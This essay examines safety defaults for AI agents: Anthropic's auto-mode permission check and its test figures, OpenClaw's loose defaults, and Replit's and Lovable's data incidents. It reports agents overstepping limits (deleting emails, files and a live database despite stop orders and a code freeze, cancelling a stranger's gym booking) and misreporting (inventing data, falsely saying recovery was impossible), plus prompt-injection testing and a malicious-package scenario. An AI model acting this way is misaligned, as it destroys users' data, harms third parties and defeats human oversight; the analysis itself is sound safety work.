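Testers refused about 15 per cent of the commands that the check blocked and only 5 per cent of those it allowed. It seems that the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to catch, so people did little to fill the model's gaps.

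Approval fatigue explains part of the poor result. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's performance stayed level. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. Showing fewer prompts would help, but on these figures users would still approve most dangerous commands, since testers approved about five out of six even early in a session.

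The testers' catch rate is far below the 39 per cent of silent defects that programmers fixed in the laboratory, and less than half the 30 per cent that the inbox example assumed for unskilled users. At the testers' rate, having every inbox user read every prompt would cost almost $14 million in total, compared with $10 million for doing nothing.

### Reasons to doubt the size of the gap

The experiment probably understates how carefully people review commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk. A programmer protecting a year of work might read more carefully. Still, the testers presumably knew more about shell commands than most people do, since a chart caption reproduced in Willison's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes them as developers, meaning programmers.

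It probably also overstates how well the check works, because the commands were clearly dangerous and a model given a long list of dangerous commands should recognise them. Much of the trouble in real use comes from commands that are fine in one situation and disastrous in another. Anthropic examined what its early version had missed among the 52 real actions and found that the check had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes), and the check took this as consent to overwrite shared history. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found far more misses when it independently tested an earlier version on deliberately ambiguous requests, which are harder than ordinary traffic.

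Anthropic also does not report how many harmless commands either side refused in the experiment. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The low rate of needless blocks in the earlier test makes it unlikely that excessive blocking explains the score, but the two figures come from different versions and different commands.

Anthropic also ran the study on its own product, and it profits when the agent works without stopping. It advertises that people at business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes. The difference between 143 and 937 is too large for a modest bias to explain. It is good evidence that approval prompts work badly against obvious dangers, but much weaker evidence that the check would do better than an attentive project owner in ambiguous cases. An outside group could test that by repeating the experiment with ambiguous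 commands and participants' own code.

### Harm in real sessions

A second comparison from Anthropic does concern people's own work. It covers sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded how severe any harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live company database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

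These percentages are hard to interpret because they are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose, with invented figures, that people run 100,000 sessions in each mode and 63 in each end in serious unintended harm, so the two modes are equally dangerous. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares are 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, as reported. Ruling this out would require the number of sessions in each mode and the proportion flagged, and the announcement gives neither.

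People had also picked their own mode, because auto mode was not yet the default. Those who tried it early may have been more experienced or had better backups, which would make auto mode look safer than it is. The comparison could also understate its safety, because auto mode lets the agent work longer without a pause, so each session has more opportunities for something to go wrong. The results are consistent with auto mode being safer, but they don't show how much safer, or that the mode caused the difference.

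### Deliberate attacks

The check has to stop attacks as well as accidents. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the check in response, mainly by giving it more information about the project, such as whether code was going to a public destination. The share of attacks missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Some of those attacks were new to Anthropic, so the improvement didn't come just from memorising the examples.

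The most striking claim in the announcement is that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic commissioned, ran the tests, using 72 scenarios ten times each. But the result is very weak evidence of the check's effect, because the models resisted almost all attacks without it. With the approval prompts and the check switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time. The effect of a check is easier to see in the results for Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, where attacks succeeded 19.03 per cent of the time with full access and 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's automatic reviewer. OpenAI had released a newer version of that reviewer by the time the results appeared.

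Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands, and he wants independent confirmation of the results on prompt injection. He gives the example of a software package whose instructions include downloading some model files before running the tests. The command looks like routine preparation, but the program that fetches the files is malicious and steals whatever data it can find. Willison doesn't see how any version of auto mode could catch this. He would prefer to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do damage, which again requires configuring a sandbox.

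### Commands and plans

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. In plan mode the agent explores the project, normally without editing anything, and describes what it intends to do. The user can then approve the plan or send it back with changes.

Perhaps people judge an agent's plan better than its commands. Someone who wanted a new login page can tell that a plan to redesign the whole site goes too far. To judge a shell command, the same person may need to know its syntax and what is on the server. The command may also arrive after 40 harmless ones, whereas the plan comes at the start, when the user is still thinking about the task.

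The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, though. Users can reject a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. The approval screen includes the option "No, keep planning", so a rejection may just be a request for changes. Even if users checked plans and commands equally carefully, they would reject more plans if more of the plans were wrong. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were dangerous, or how many dangerous plans users accepted. Researchers could measure how often users accept dangerous plans by hiding a harmful step in a plan, as the testers' experiment did with a command.

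Even so, given these figures, it seems sensible for the user to judge the plan and the automated check to screen the commands. Claude Code already lets users approve a plan and have the agent carry it out in auto mode. They cannot rely on the plan alone, because an agent may depart from it.

Auto mode works against this division in one respect. According to Anthropic's documentation, it nudges the agent to keep going without stopping for clarifying questions. Removing a question that only the user can answer, like the one before a bulk deletion in the inbox example, could do much more harm than removing a hundred prompts that nobody reads.

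### From programmers to everyone else

The published results all concern coding, but auto mode is no longer a default only for coding. On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The company had already started to combine its ordinary chatbot with Cowork, an agent that carries out tasks outside programming. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork and chat are now one Claude* promises "You keep the final say" to these customers, many of whom will never have seen a shell command.

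Unskilled users would probably catch even fewer dangerous commands than the testers did, which strengthens the case for an automated check. But the check may also do worse outside programming. It lets the agent edit project files freely because programmers can use the version history to undo mistakes, but a folder of family documents often has no such history. A list of forbidden commands also can't distinguish an email to the wrong person from one to the right person. Anthropic says it used what it learned from testing Claude Code to strengthen auto mode in its other products, but the announcement gives no catch rates for them.

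Even with the check, the company still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that customers depend on. This is compatible with the testers' poor performance, because an engineer who examines one change and is accountable for it is doing something quite different from clicking through 50 prompts. The check also misses one clearly dangerous command in nine, which is too many for a hospital's database. But the advice helps only people who can recognise a high-stakes change in advance and understand what they are reviewing.

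Users of the browser version get similar advice about a much wider range of tasks. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists automatic approval as the default in the Cowork side panel, but advises people to "stay close" or consider approving actions manually when money, important files or messages sent in their name are involved. These cases cover much of what someone might want a browser agent for. The advice also sends the least experienced users back to approval prompts when a mistake would do the most harm.

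Organisations get more help with the change than individuals do. Business administrators had extra time to review auto mode before it became their default, while someone using Claude Code alone got a notice at the start of a session. In November, Anthropic introduced Claude Approvals, which can approve finished code changes under a policy that a team writes. Help Net Security's *Claude Ship gives AI a seat on both sides of code review* (2026) reports that Anthropic advises most customers to run it in observe-only mode at first, which lets a team compare the tool's decisions with its own before relying on them.

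The browser guide describes stricter protections for private users. In every mode, the agent must ask before entering sensitive information into a website, and Anthropic prohibits it from making purchases or permanently deleting emails and files. A ban on deletion requires no action from the user and would have suited Yue's inbox. However, the guide doesn't specify whether separate software enforces the ban or the model is only instructed to obey it, and instructions did not protect the inbox in Yue's case.

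## OpenClaw: an expert's tool in the hands of beginners

Anthropic could replace approval prompts with an automated check because it sells Claude Code and runs the model behind it. OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, is free software that anyone may download, change and pass on. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, started it as an experiment and first published it in November 2025. One of the maintainers who look after its code warned beginners not to use it, but within weeks beginners were queueing to have it installed.

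### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server and uses a language model from a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepSeek. The user gives it orders through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. It can run any shell command, read and change files, send messages to anyone and work on a schedule. If it controls a browser that is logged in to the user's accounts, it can use those accounts too. Extensions called "skills" help it do particular jobs.

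The table shows some of the default settings that OpenClaw described in its security guide in May 2026.

| What might happen | What the default settings do |
|---|---|
| A stranger messages the agent | The agent replies with a pairing code and ignores the message until the user approves the sender |
| Someone tries to control the agent from another computer | OpenClaw accepts connections only from the computer it runs on |
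| The agent decides to run a shell command | The command runs without an approval prompt |
| A command would damage the user's files | The sandbox that could contain the damage is off |

These settings restrict strangers much more than they restrict the agent itself. Rules about strangers could not protect Yue from an agent that was carrying out what it took to be her own request. They don't stop prompt injection either, because the hidden instructions arrive in a web page or email that the user asked the agent to read. OpenClaw admits in the guide that nobody has solved prompt injection and that instructions to the model are only "soft guidance". Firm limits have to come from settings such as the sandbox, which a new user must find and switch on.

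The project chose these defaults deliberately. The guide describes running commands without prompts as "intentional UX" (user experience). OpenClaw's documentation page *Exec approvals* calls this "YOLO" ("you only live once") mode and describes it as "now the default", which suggests that an earlier version was stricter.

Leaving out approval prompts may reduce safety less than it seems to, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But Claude Code replaces the prompts with an automated check, while a new OpenClaw user gets neither. In a post on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger points out that users can connect OpenAI's Codex and have its reviewer judge each action, but this helps only people who know that such a reviewer exists.

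### What the project leaves to the user

OpenClaw's guide assumes a "trusted operator", a person who controls the computer and the agent. This person is supposed to decide who may talk to the agent, where it may act and what it may access, starting with the least access that works. The guide also recommends regularly typing a command to run a security audit. The audit can fix some settings automatically, but the fixes listed in the guide don't include turning on the sandbox or the approval prompts.

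For people who want more protection, the guide offers a "Hardened baseline in 60 seconds", about 20 lines of settings to copy into a configuration file. A programmer might do this in a minute, but a beginner would first have to find the file. The beginner would then discover that the agent could no longer run commands or access files, even though they may have installed it to do those things.

The project also limits what it counts as a security fault. Maintainers usually close prompt injection reports unless the attacker got past a boundary such as the sandbox. OpenClaw's security policy, which calls the software "a labor of love", excludes harm from using it in ways the documentation advises against.

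Maintainers need some rule like this. Steinberger counts 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026, of which the project closed 746 as invalid. Many of these treated the agent's ability to run commands as a flaw, although it was built to run them. But a beginner who never switched on the sandbox has no sandbox for an attack to break through, so under this rule an attack on the default installation can do serious damage without revealing anything the project would call a vulnerability.

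The documentation has also become more reassuring. In May, the guide said there was no "perfectly secure" setup. By late November, the front page of the security documentation, OpenClaw's *Security*, said that OpenClaw "ships with conservative defaults" and that people who keep them are "in good shape". The defaults it cites all concern who can reach the agent. OpenClaw's *Security trust model*, a more detailed page, still listed running commands without prompts as the default in September.

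### The warning and the queues

In January 2026, a maintainer known as Shadow wrote on Discord that if you can't understand how to run a command line, OpenClaw is "far too dangerous of a project for you to use safely". This was a fair description of the software. Users run the audit from the command line, enter the strict settings in a configuration file, and may have to end a process on the computer to stop a runaway agent.

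The warning had little visible effect on adoption. The security company Bitsight found 679 copies of OpenClaw exposed to the public internet on 27 January and 31,674 on 8 February, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. The current default settings would not expose OpenClaw to the internet on an ordinary computer, but those in the project's ready-made server packages accept outside connections.

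In March, Tencent held an OpenClaw installation session at its headquarters in Shenzhen that drew long queues. CNA's *China's 'lobster' craze* reported that about 1,000 people came to a similar session near Baidu's headquarters in Beijing on 11 March. (The nickname "lobster" comes from OpenClaw's logo.) The Wire China found retirees and housewives among those queueing at such events. An advertising employee at Baidu told CNA that he hadn't installed OpenClaw himself because the process could be complicated and it was easier to "let the engineers help set it up".

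People who couldn't get to an event could hire an installer. CNA found installers on Chinese resale and social media platforms charging 20 to 299 yuan (about $3 to $43) for remote or in-home installation. After official warnings on 10 March, sellers began to advertise removal too. UDN's *OpenClaw隱患多難刪除 大陸業者趁機推出付費卸載*, a Taiwanese report in Chinese, describes a Shanghai merchant who charged 199 yuan for removal and others who charged 299 yuan for installation and 199 for removal. Social media users joked about customers paying the same shop 498 yuan to install the software and then remove it.

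Shadow's warning had relied on OpenClaw being hard to install for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Engineers and paid helpers removed that obstacle without teaching their customers the skills that installation had required. Those customers may never have seen the warning, which appeared in English in a chat room for enthusiasts.

But beginners also heard that they didn't need expertise. Datawhale's *Security and Threat Modeling*, a chapter in a Chinese community tutorial, tells readers that they don't need to be security experts and should "just get three things right". In February, the founder of ai.com promoted a version of OpenClaw that people could use "without any technical skills". Willison (2026) noted at the time that visitors to the site could only reserve a name.

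### Harm to users and to other people

One of the new users, a Shanghai consultant named Luo, tried QClaw, a Tencent tool that lets people set up OpenClaw and send it instructions through WeChat. He asked it to sort his files into two folders, and it permanently erased dozens of documents, including reports he had written for clients. "I will not let AI touch my work computer again," he told The Wire China. Other Chinese users reported that their agents had given strangers personal information or company accounts. Some ran up large bills by leaving the agent running in the background.

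Luo could hardly have prevented this by reading more carefully. He had made a simple request to sort his files into folders, which gave him no reason to expect deletion. A tool that moved unwanted files to a recycle bin would have let him undo the mistake.

Expertise did not protect Yue either. OpenClaw lost her instruction to wait when it condensed a conversation that had grown too long. Screenshots on Willison's site show her asking at 6:00 pm what the agent was doing. Over the next three minutes, she ordered it to stop three times, ending with "STOP OPENCLAW", while it continued to run commands. One command included a note about a "nuclear option" for every email older than 15 February that wasn't on her keep list.

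An early version of OpenClaw recognised only one form of the stop command, and an update made it accept other languages and extra punctuation. It isn't clear whether this explains why Yue failed to stop the agent.

Jamieson O'Reilly, who advises OpenClaw on security, probably understands its dangers as well as anyone. In Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, he said he would "by no means" give an OpenClaw agent unrestricted access to his business.

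These cases don't show how often OpenClaw causes harm. There are no official figures for the number of users in China, and people who lose their files are more likely to talk to a reporter than people whose files are fine.

Some of the people harmed were not users themselves. The agent that tampered with the gym bookings in Australia was OpenClaw, according to TechSpot. It told its user that it had tested a flaw in the booking system by cancelling the place of the first person on the waiting list, which moved the user from fourth to third. In February, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain a charting library, rejected a code change from an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw. The account then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Willison points out that the agent's owner could easily have prompted the attack. Whether the owner or the agent was at fault, a warning to users could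 not have protected Shambaugh or the person on the waiting list.

### Official warnings and an easier installer

China's national internet emergency centre responded quickly, warning on 10 March that OpenClaw's default security settings were extremely fragile and that an attacker who found a way in could easily take full control, UDN reported. The centre told organisations and individuals to restrict the agent's permissions. It also listed as a hazard that the agent might misinterpret what its user wanted, which describes what happened to Luo better than an attack does.

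Government agencies and state-owned companies, including major banks, received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. The Wire China calls these limits a ban on deploying it. Later in March, the cyberspace authorities told companies, in a list of best practices, to keep humans in charge of high-risk actions.

Private users therefore had to carry out the advice themselves, while state employees had a rule that someone else could enforce. Private users were also being encouraged to use agents, since the central government wanted them widely adopted and districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi had drafted measures to support businesses built around OpenClaw.

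Chinese authorities were also drafting industry and national standards that month, including a security framework for agents, according to Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing. One possible measure was to give each agent an identity that the authorities could trace to its owner. This would help someone harmed by another person's agent find out whom to complain to. But it would do little for an owner like Luo, and it might make owners responsible for behaviour they couldn't have foreseen.

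By September, the OpenClaw craze in China had faded. Capelouto (2026), in *OpenClaw agent hype dies down in China*, attributes this largely to the difficulty of getting started and the cost of the model. Installers had removed that difficulty in March, but it evidently returned when people had to keep the software running.

OpenClaw had just made that obstacle smaller. Version 2.0, released on 30 August, was meant to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app, according to the OpenClaw announcement. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also lists simplified installation among the main changes. The installer looks for AI services the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude login, and checks that the chosen model can answer. TechSpot reports that most configuration no longer happens during the first run, because users can finish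 it by talking to the agent.

The release also improved security, though it left the sandbox off by default. It keeps passwords out of the chat history, shows where a plugin comes from before installing it, and cancels an approval if the automation it covers begins to behave differently.

### What a free project owes

The case for leaving responsibility with users is stronger for OpenClaw than for a commercial product. Steinberger and the other maintainers gave their work away, and users can read every line of it. Most of the maintainers have day jobs, and the project has no budget to pay people who report faults. If publishing code meant supervising every stranger who ran it, many volunteers would stop publishing, and skilled users would lose tools they can manage well. European product liability law makes a related distinction for free software supplied outside a business.

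Steinberger also argues that openness makes the software safer, because outsiders can find its faults and offer fixes. The project had published 535 of the security reports it received by the end of April. A project member quoted in it-daily's *Largest update to date* invites people to "tell us if we messed up", and the project emphasises that it has no business model that would lock anyone in. However, it can't make users keep its safeguards, since anyone can remove them from their own copy.

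These are good reasons not to hold volunteers liable for every deleted file, but weaker reasons for choosing loose defaults. Beginners may not know that a safeguard exists if it is off by default, and experts can turn off any they dislike.

Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenClaw turned on a safeguard by default. Experts who don't want it spend a minute turning it off, which costs each $1 at $60 an hour. Beginners leave it on. As in the inbox example, the safeguard prevents 80 per cent of an expected loss of $10 and costs $1 in lost convenience, so each beginner gains $7. The default is then worthwhile if more than one user in eight is a beginner. This leaves out the maintainers' work, which is small if the safeguard already exists and much larger if they have to build it.

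An easier installer should raise the share of beginners, which strengthens the case for stricter defaults. This is the main difficulty with relying on the warning after version 2.0. A project can reasonably tell beginners to stay away, and it can reasonably make its software easy for them to install, but doing both leaves the warning with very little to do. Keeping installation difficult would be a poor solution, because it selects for patience or for having 20 yuan to spend, and complicated software is also easier to set up badly. (A test of competence would be a more direct filter.)

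The sandbox is a harder case than the example suggests. OpenClaw's version normally relies on Docker, a separate program, and by default a sandboxed agent can't see the user's working files. Such an agent could not have sorted Luo's folders, and a frustrated beginner might turn the sandbox off on the first day. Narrower safeguards would suit beginners better, such as a recycle bin, a single confirmation question before any bulk deletion, and an instruction to wait that stays in effect throughout a long conversation.

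Warnings can help. The market for removing OpenClaw suggests that the official warnings in March changed some people's minds, though only after they had installed it. A warning works best when it reaches people before they decide and when they have an alternative. TechSpot notes that companies have copied OpenClaw's approach in products such as ChatGPT Work and Claude Cowork, so beginners can now avoid OpenClaw and still use an agent.

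It is also doubtful that OpenClaw still fully counts as a volunteer project. By the spring of 2026, Tencent was supplying full-time maintainers, OpenAI employed Steinberger and provided free use of its models, and NVIDIA had contributed engineering time. Steinberger writes that because companies were running OpenClaw in production, most of the security work addressed threats to groups sharing an agent, "threats most users never hit". The project evidently could do extra work for people who used its software in ways he hadn't planned, but it did so more readily for companies than for beginners.

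Steinberger's complaint about a critical study shows how OpenClaw's loose defaults can escape notice. Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He objected that they had disabled guardrails and allowed broad shell access without a sandbox, then presented the results as what users get "out of the box". The project's own guide describes broad shell access and no sandbox as the default, though he was right that OpenClaw isn't designed for an agent shared with hostile strangers.

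A programmer who publishes an experiment for other programmers, with a clear warning, has probably done enough. Once the project's developers build an installer for newcomers, they should choose the project's defaults with those newcomers in mind. That doesn't require them to compensate newcomers or guarantee that the agent behaves well.

### Companies that package the agent

Dozens of Chinese companies released similar tools within a few weeks in early 2026, often by building OpenClaw into them. These companies had less excuse than the OpenClaw project for loose default settings. Tencent, for example, has paid engineers and can change the settings before customers see them, and it chose to offer OpenClaw through WeChat, an app that people use without any technical knowledge. A company that builds OpenClaw into its product is a developer, even if volunteers wrote most of the code, because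 it decides which safeguards its customers get. It can't rely on a warning if it offers the product in a way that encourages people to ignore that warning.

The published account of Luo's loss doesn't make clear whether the fault lay in OpenClaw, in Tencent's additions or in the language model. This makes little difference for him, because Tencent was the only party he had dealt with, and it could have tested what happened when someone asked QClaw to tidy a folder.

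Someone who charges 20 yuan to install OpenClaw can't take on the same duty or watch over the agent afterwards. But an installer may be the only person with technical knowledge who touches the customer's computer. Setting up a backup and showing the customer how to stop the agent would take a few minutes. Engineers at a company's installation event could do this for a thousand people.

If packagers were held responsible, some might withdraw their products, and some beginners would then go back to the original version or to paid strangers who access their computers remotely. A packager can also fix only its own copy. If dozens of companies each had to stop the agent from forgetting an instruction to wait, they would repeat the same work, and people who installed OpenClaw directly could still lose their emails. OpenClaw's maintainers, some of whom Tencent already pays, could fix the problem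 once for everyone.

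## Replit: a deleted database and the defaults changed afterwards

OpenClaw's maintainers had told beginners not to use it, but Replit, a Californian company, sought them as customers. On its website, people describe the software they want and an AI agent builds it, a practice called "vibe coding". Replit promoted the story of an operations manager "with 0 coding skills" whose program saved his company $145,000, according to *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025), a report from The Register that the AI Incident Database reproduces. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted a customer's live data, and the company began changing its defaults within days.

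### Nine days with the agent

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for founders of subscription software companies. He was using Replit to build a web app around a database of business contacts. Both the app and the database were on Replit, according to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post. He had built his first prototype in a few hours, and three and a half days into this project he had spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan.

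Then Lemkin noticed that the agent was hiding bugs behind invented data and reports. He later described finding a database of 4,000 fictional people. He declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes his instruction to the agent as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". In its own account, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. When Lemkin returned to the project, the agent had deleted the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

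The agent also told Lemkin that he could not get the data back. It said that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not cover databases and that every version of this one was gone. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data, while Fast Company reports that Replit did.

It is less clear why the agent deleted the records. The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked", and SaaStr's account adds that this happened after database queries came back empty. @IT, a Japanese technology site, reports instead that the agent had judged re-creating the tables to be the cleanest fix. A model's explanation of its own mistake is also generated text, so the agent's claim that it panicked is poor evidence of what went wrong. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent working on the development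 version had deleted data from the live database. NDTV reported that he called this unacceptable, promised an investigation and offered Lemkin a refund.

### How much Lemkin knew

Fortune's article calls the project a "software engineer's experiment", which doesn't fit Lemkin's description of himself. In SaaStr's *The Complete Guide to Vibe Coding*, he expects "real" developers to find him naive. He had co-founded a software company that reached $200 million in annual revenue and thought this gave him more experience than most business people who try vibe coding. In another SaaStr article, he says he has built more than ten apps without writing a line of traditional code.

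He therefore knew much more about the software business than Replit's typical beginner, including what a code freeze was. But he didn't know that the version he was experimenting with and the live version shared a database. In its account, SaaStr asked whether this was "our fault" and explained that nobody there had imagined such an arrangement.

Professional programmers learn early to keep test data and live data apart. In the Replit forum thread *Change Management on Deployed Apps*, one contributor says this distinction is one of the things "non-tech people" ask about most. Another user in the thread had read about it and tried to set up two databases, but the agent deleted the existing one in the process. The user recovered the data but gave up on separating test data from live data.

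Lemkin later wrote that people who build apps this way need to learn the disciplines around coding more than coding itself. Even when a product writes the code, its users may still need to know what a programmer would have checked.

### Why eleven warnings did not work

Like any instructions to an agent, Lemkin's warnings were only part of the text the model used to produce its next command, along with the program's code and any error messages. When the database receives a command to delete records, it checks whether the sender's login has permission to do so. Lemkin's freeze existed only in the chat, and the agent's login still had permission to delete records.

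Lemkin estimates that adding "NO CHANGES WITHOUT ASKING" to every prompt reduces unwanted changes by roughly 80 per cent, but says the effect disappears once the user stops. This is one user's impression, but even a reduction of that size could leave a substantial risk. If, to use an invented figure, an agent makes an unwanted change in one of every 200 actions, an 80 per cent reduction would lower the rate to one in 1,000. Over 1,000 actions, the chance of at least one unwanted change would still be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, if each action carries the same independent risk. Most such changes would be harmless, but the warning doesn't make the agent more careful about the harmful ones.

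The table compares a warning with two other ways to stop an agent from deleting live records.

| Control | What happens when the agent issues the command | What the control depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the chat | The database deletes the records | The model following the instruction every time |
| Approval prompt | The command waits for the user's answer | The user understanding the command and knowing which database it affects |
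| Login without permission to delete | The database refuses | Somebody having set the permission on every database that matters |

An approval prompt might have saved Lemkin's data if it had stated in plain words that 1,206 live records were about to be deleted. A prompt that showed only a command to re-create some tables might not have helped, because he believed his experiments had their own database and could have approved the command even if he understood it.

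*When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) uses the incident to argue that permissions work at the wrong level. Users set limits on a whole task, but permissions cover single operations, and a series of acceptable operations can produce a result that nobody authorised. This is a serious problem when someone asks an agent to tidy an inbox, because each deletion may look reasonable. The argument applies less well to Lemkin's case. He wanted no changes at all, and read-only access to the live database would have prevented the deletion whatever steps came before it.

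That login would not have enforced the rest of his freeze, because the agent could still have rewritten the app's code or filled a test database with fictional people. On 20 July, Lemkin wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze, and he reported that the agent broke a new one seconds later.

### What Replit changed

Masad announced most of the changes on 20 July, and Replit added others over the following months. The changes differ greatly in what they require of the user.

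| Change | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Separate test and live databases, with the agent unable to modify the live one | Nothing for new apps, but some older ones need a setting turned on |
| Access for the agent to Replit's own documentation | Ask the agent about recovery |
| Easier restoration from saved checkpoints | Know that checkpoints exist and choose the right one |
| A planning mode in which the agent discusses changes without making them | Switch to it, since the building mode is the default |
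| Four levels of autonomy for the agent | Decide how much independence is safe |

The separate databases are the most important change for beginners, because they protect people who have never heard of the problem. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported a trial version that same month, and by late 2026 the separation was standard. Replit's documentation states that the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read from a copy of it. The live database opens in read-only mode for users, who have to turn on editing to change anything by hand. Replit's support staff can restore a deleted database within seven days of its removal.

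The protection has gaps. It covers the database that Replit manages, so someone who has connected another company's database can't rely on it. SaaStr understood that Replit would move existing apps to the new arrangement automatically, but Replit still tells owners of some older apps in its documentation to turn on a separate live database themselves. Under the old system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps wrote to the same data. Replit didn't shut down those shared databases until June 2026, and some owners then had to repair published apps that had stopped working.

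Users also have to make one decision that can destroy live data. The agent may change the structure of the test database, and Replit applies those changes to the live one when the user publishes the app. Suppose the agent renames the column "phone" to "mobile". Replit asks the user to confirm that both names refer to the same column. If the user doesn't confirm this, Replit deletes the old column from the live database, along with its phone numbers. Replit warns users of such risks and lets them try the new version on a copy of the live data first. Like the question before a bulk deletion in the inbox example, this one is about something the user knows, but Replit has to ask it in words the user understands.

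While planning mode is on, the agent makes no changes to the code, according to an announcement carried by PulseAugur, a news aggregator. Lemkin could have used it to talk to the agent during his code freeze, but he would have had to know that typing "no changes" in the ordinary mode wasn't equivalent. SaaStr doubts that the new mode amounts to a true code freeze.

Choosing an autonomy level requires even more judgement. Replit's *September 19, 2025* (2025) describes levels from Low, where the agent only carries out a task list, to Max, where it plans completely on its own. To choose between them, a beginner would need to know what the agent could damage at each level, but the descriptions cover only how independently it works.

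Users still have to turn on other safeguards themselves. In April 2026, Replit introduced a system that finds known security faults in the outside code an app uses and proposes a patch the user can apply in two clicks. Replit checks every project, but automatic repairs and email notifications are off by default, according to Plushcap (2026), a site that summarises company blogs. There is a reason to leave automatic repairs off, since a patch can break a working app, but it is harder to see why beginners should have to request email notifications.

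### Apps that looked finished

Lovable, a competitor of Replit, left a different setting to its users. Many apps made with Lovable send requests from a visitor's browser straight to the database, with a key that anyone can find in the web page. This is safe only if the database has rules, called row-level security, that limit which records each visitor can read or change. In an app for tracking debts, for example, the rules should let each person see only their own debts, and without them a stranger could copy everyone's.

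On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer and others found that apps made with Lovable often lacked adequate rules on database access. Palmer wrote in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) that Lovable's design "shifts the security burden to the implementor of the application". Somebody then scanned 1,645 apps showcased on Lovable and found 170, about 10 per cent, whose databases anyone could read without logging in. The figure of 1,645 comes only from social media posts collected on Intruder's page about the fault, *CVE-2025-48757*. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025) also reports 170 exposed apps, but Superblocks sells a rival product. Showcased apps are not a random sample, so the share among all Lovable apps could be higher or lower.

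The exposed data reportedly included names, home addresses, payment details and the secret keys that apps use to reach other services. Most of it presumably belonged to visitors, who could not inspect the app's settings. The person who built the app was also unlikely to notice the fault, because an app with an open database looks and works like a secure one. To find it, the builder would have had to request other people's data while logged out, and only someone who already suspected the problem would think to do that.

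Lovable disputes that this was a fault in its product. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), the official record as reproduced by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the issue 9.3 out of 10 for severity. It also includes Lovable's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. But a customer can accept that responsibility in a contract without knowing that row-level security exists or that the agent has not set it up properly, and would have needed to know both to protect the data.

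The company added a security scan, and Pluto Security's *CVE-2025–48757* reports that Lovable and similar platforms have improved their defaults. But Pluto, which sells security services, still finds incorrect or incomplete access rules more often than any other fault in apps built this way. Some builders override the default rules or apply them wrongly.

Faulty access rules are harder to fix with a default than Replit's shared database was. Replit could separate test data from live data without knowing what an app was for, but an access rule has to match the app's purpose. A public events calendar should show its records to everyone, and a debt tracker should not. A scan can easily detect a table with no rules, but it can't determine whether an existing rule matches what the owner intended. The platform could keep every table private until the user answers a question such as "Should visitors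 be able to see each other's addresses?" Most people could answer that without knowing what row-level security is.

Palmer had an interest in the matter because he also writes for Replit. His guide for the company, which Plushcap's *Secure Vibe Coding* summarises, points to Replit's built-in protections but also gives users 16 security tips. These include sanitising user input and protecting against CSRF, an attack that tricks a logged-in visitor's browser into sending unwanted requests. Replit evidently leaves its customers some of the same work that he criticised Lovable for leaving to its users.

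### Whether Lemkin should have protected himself

Many programmers blamed only Lemkin. They argued that someone who puts business data into an experimental app should keep a backup and not give an agent access to the live database.

A user who has seen an agent ignore instructions and still lets it work on the only copy of valuable data bears some responsibility for what follows. Lemkin had caught the agent inventing data and making changes he hadn't asked for before it deleted the database, and he didn't need technical skill to see that as a reason to stop. He could also have copied the contact list into a spreadsheet in a few minutes.

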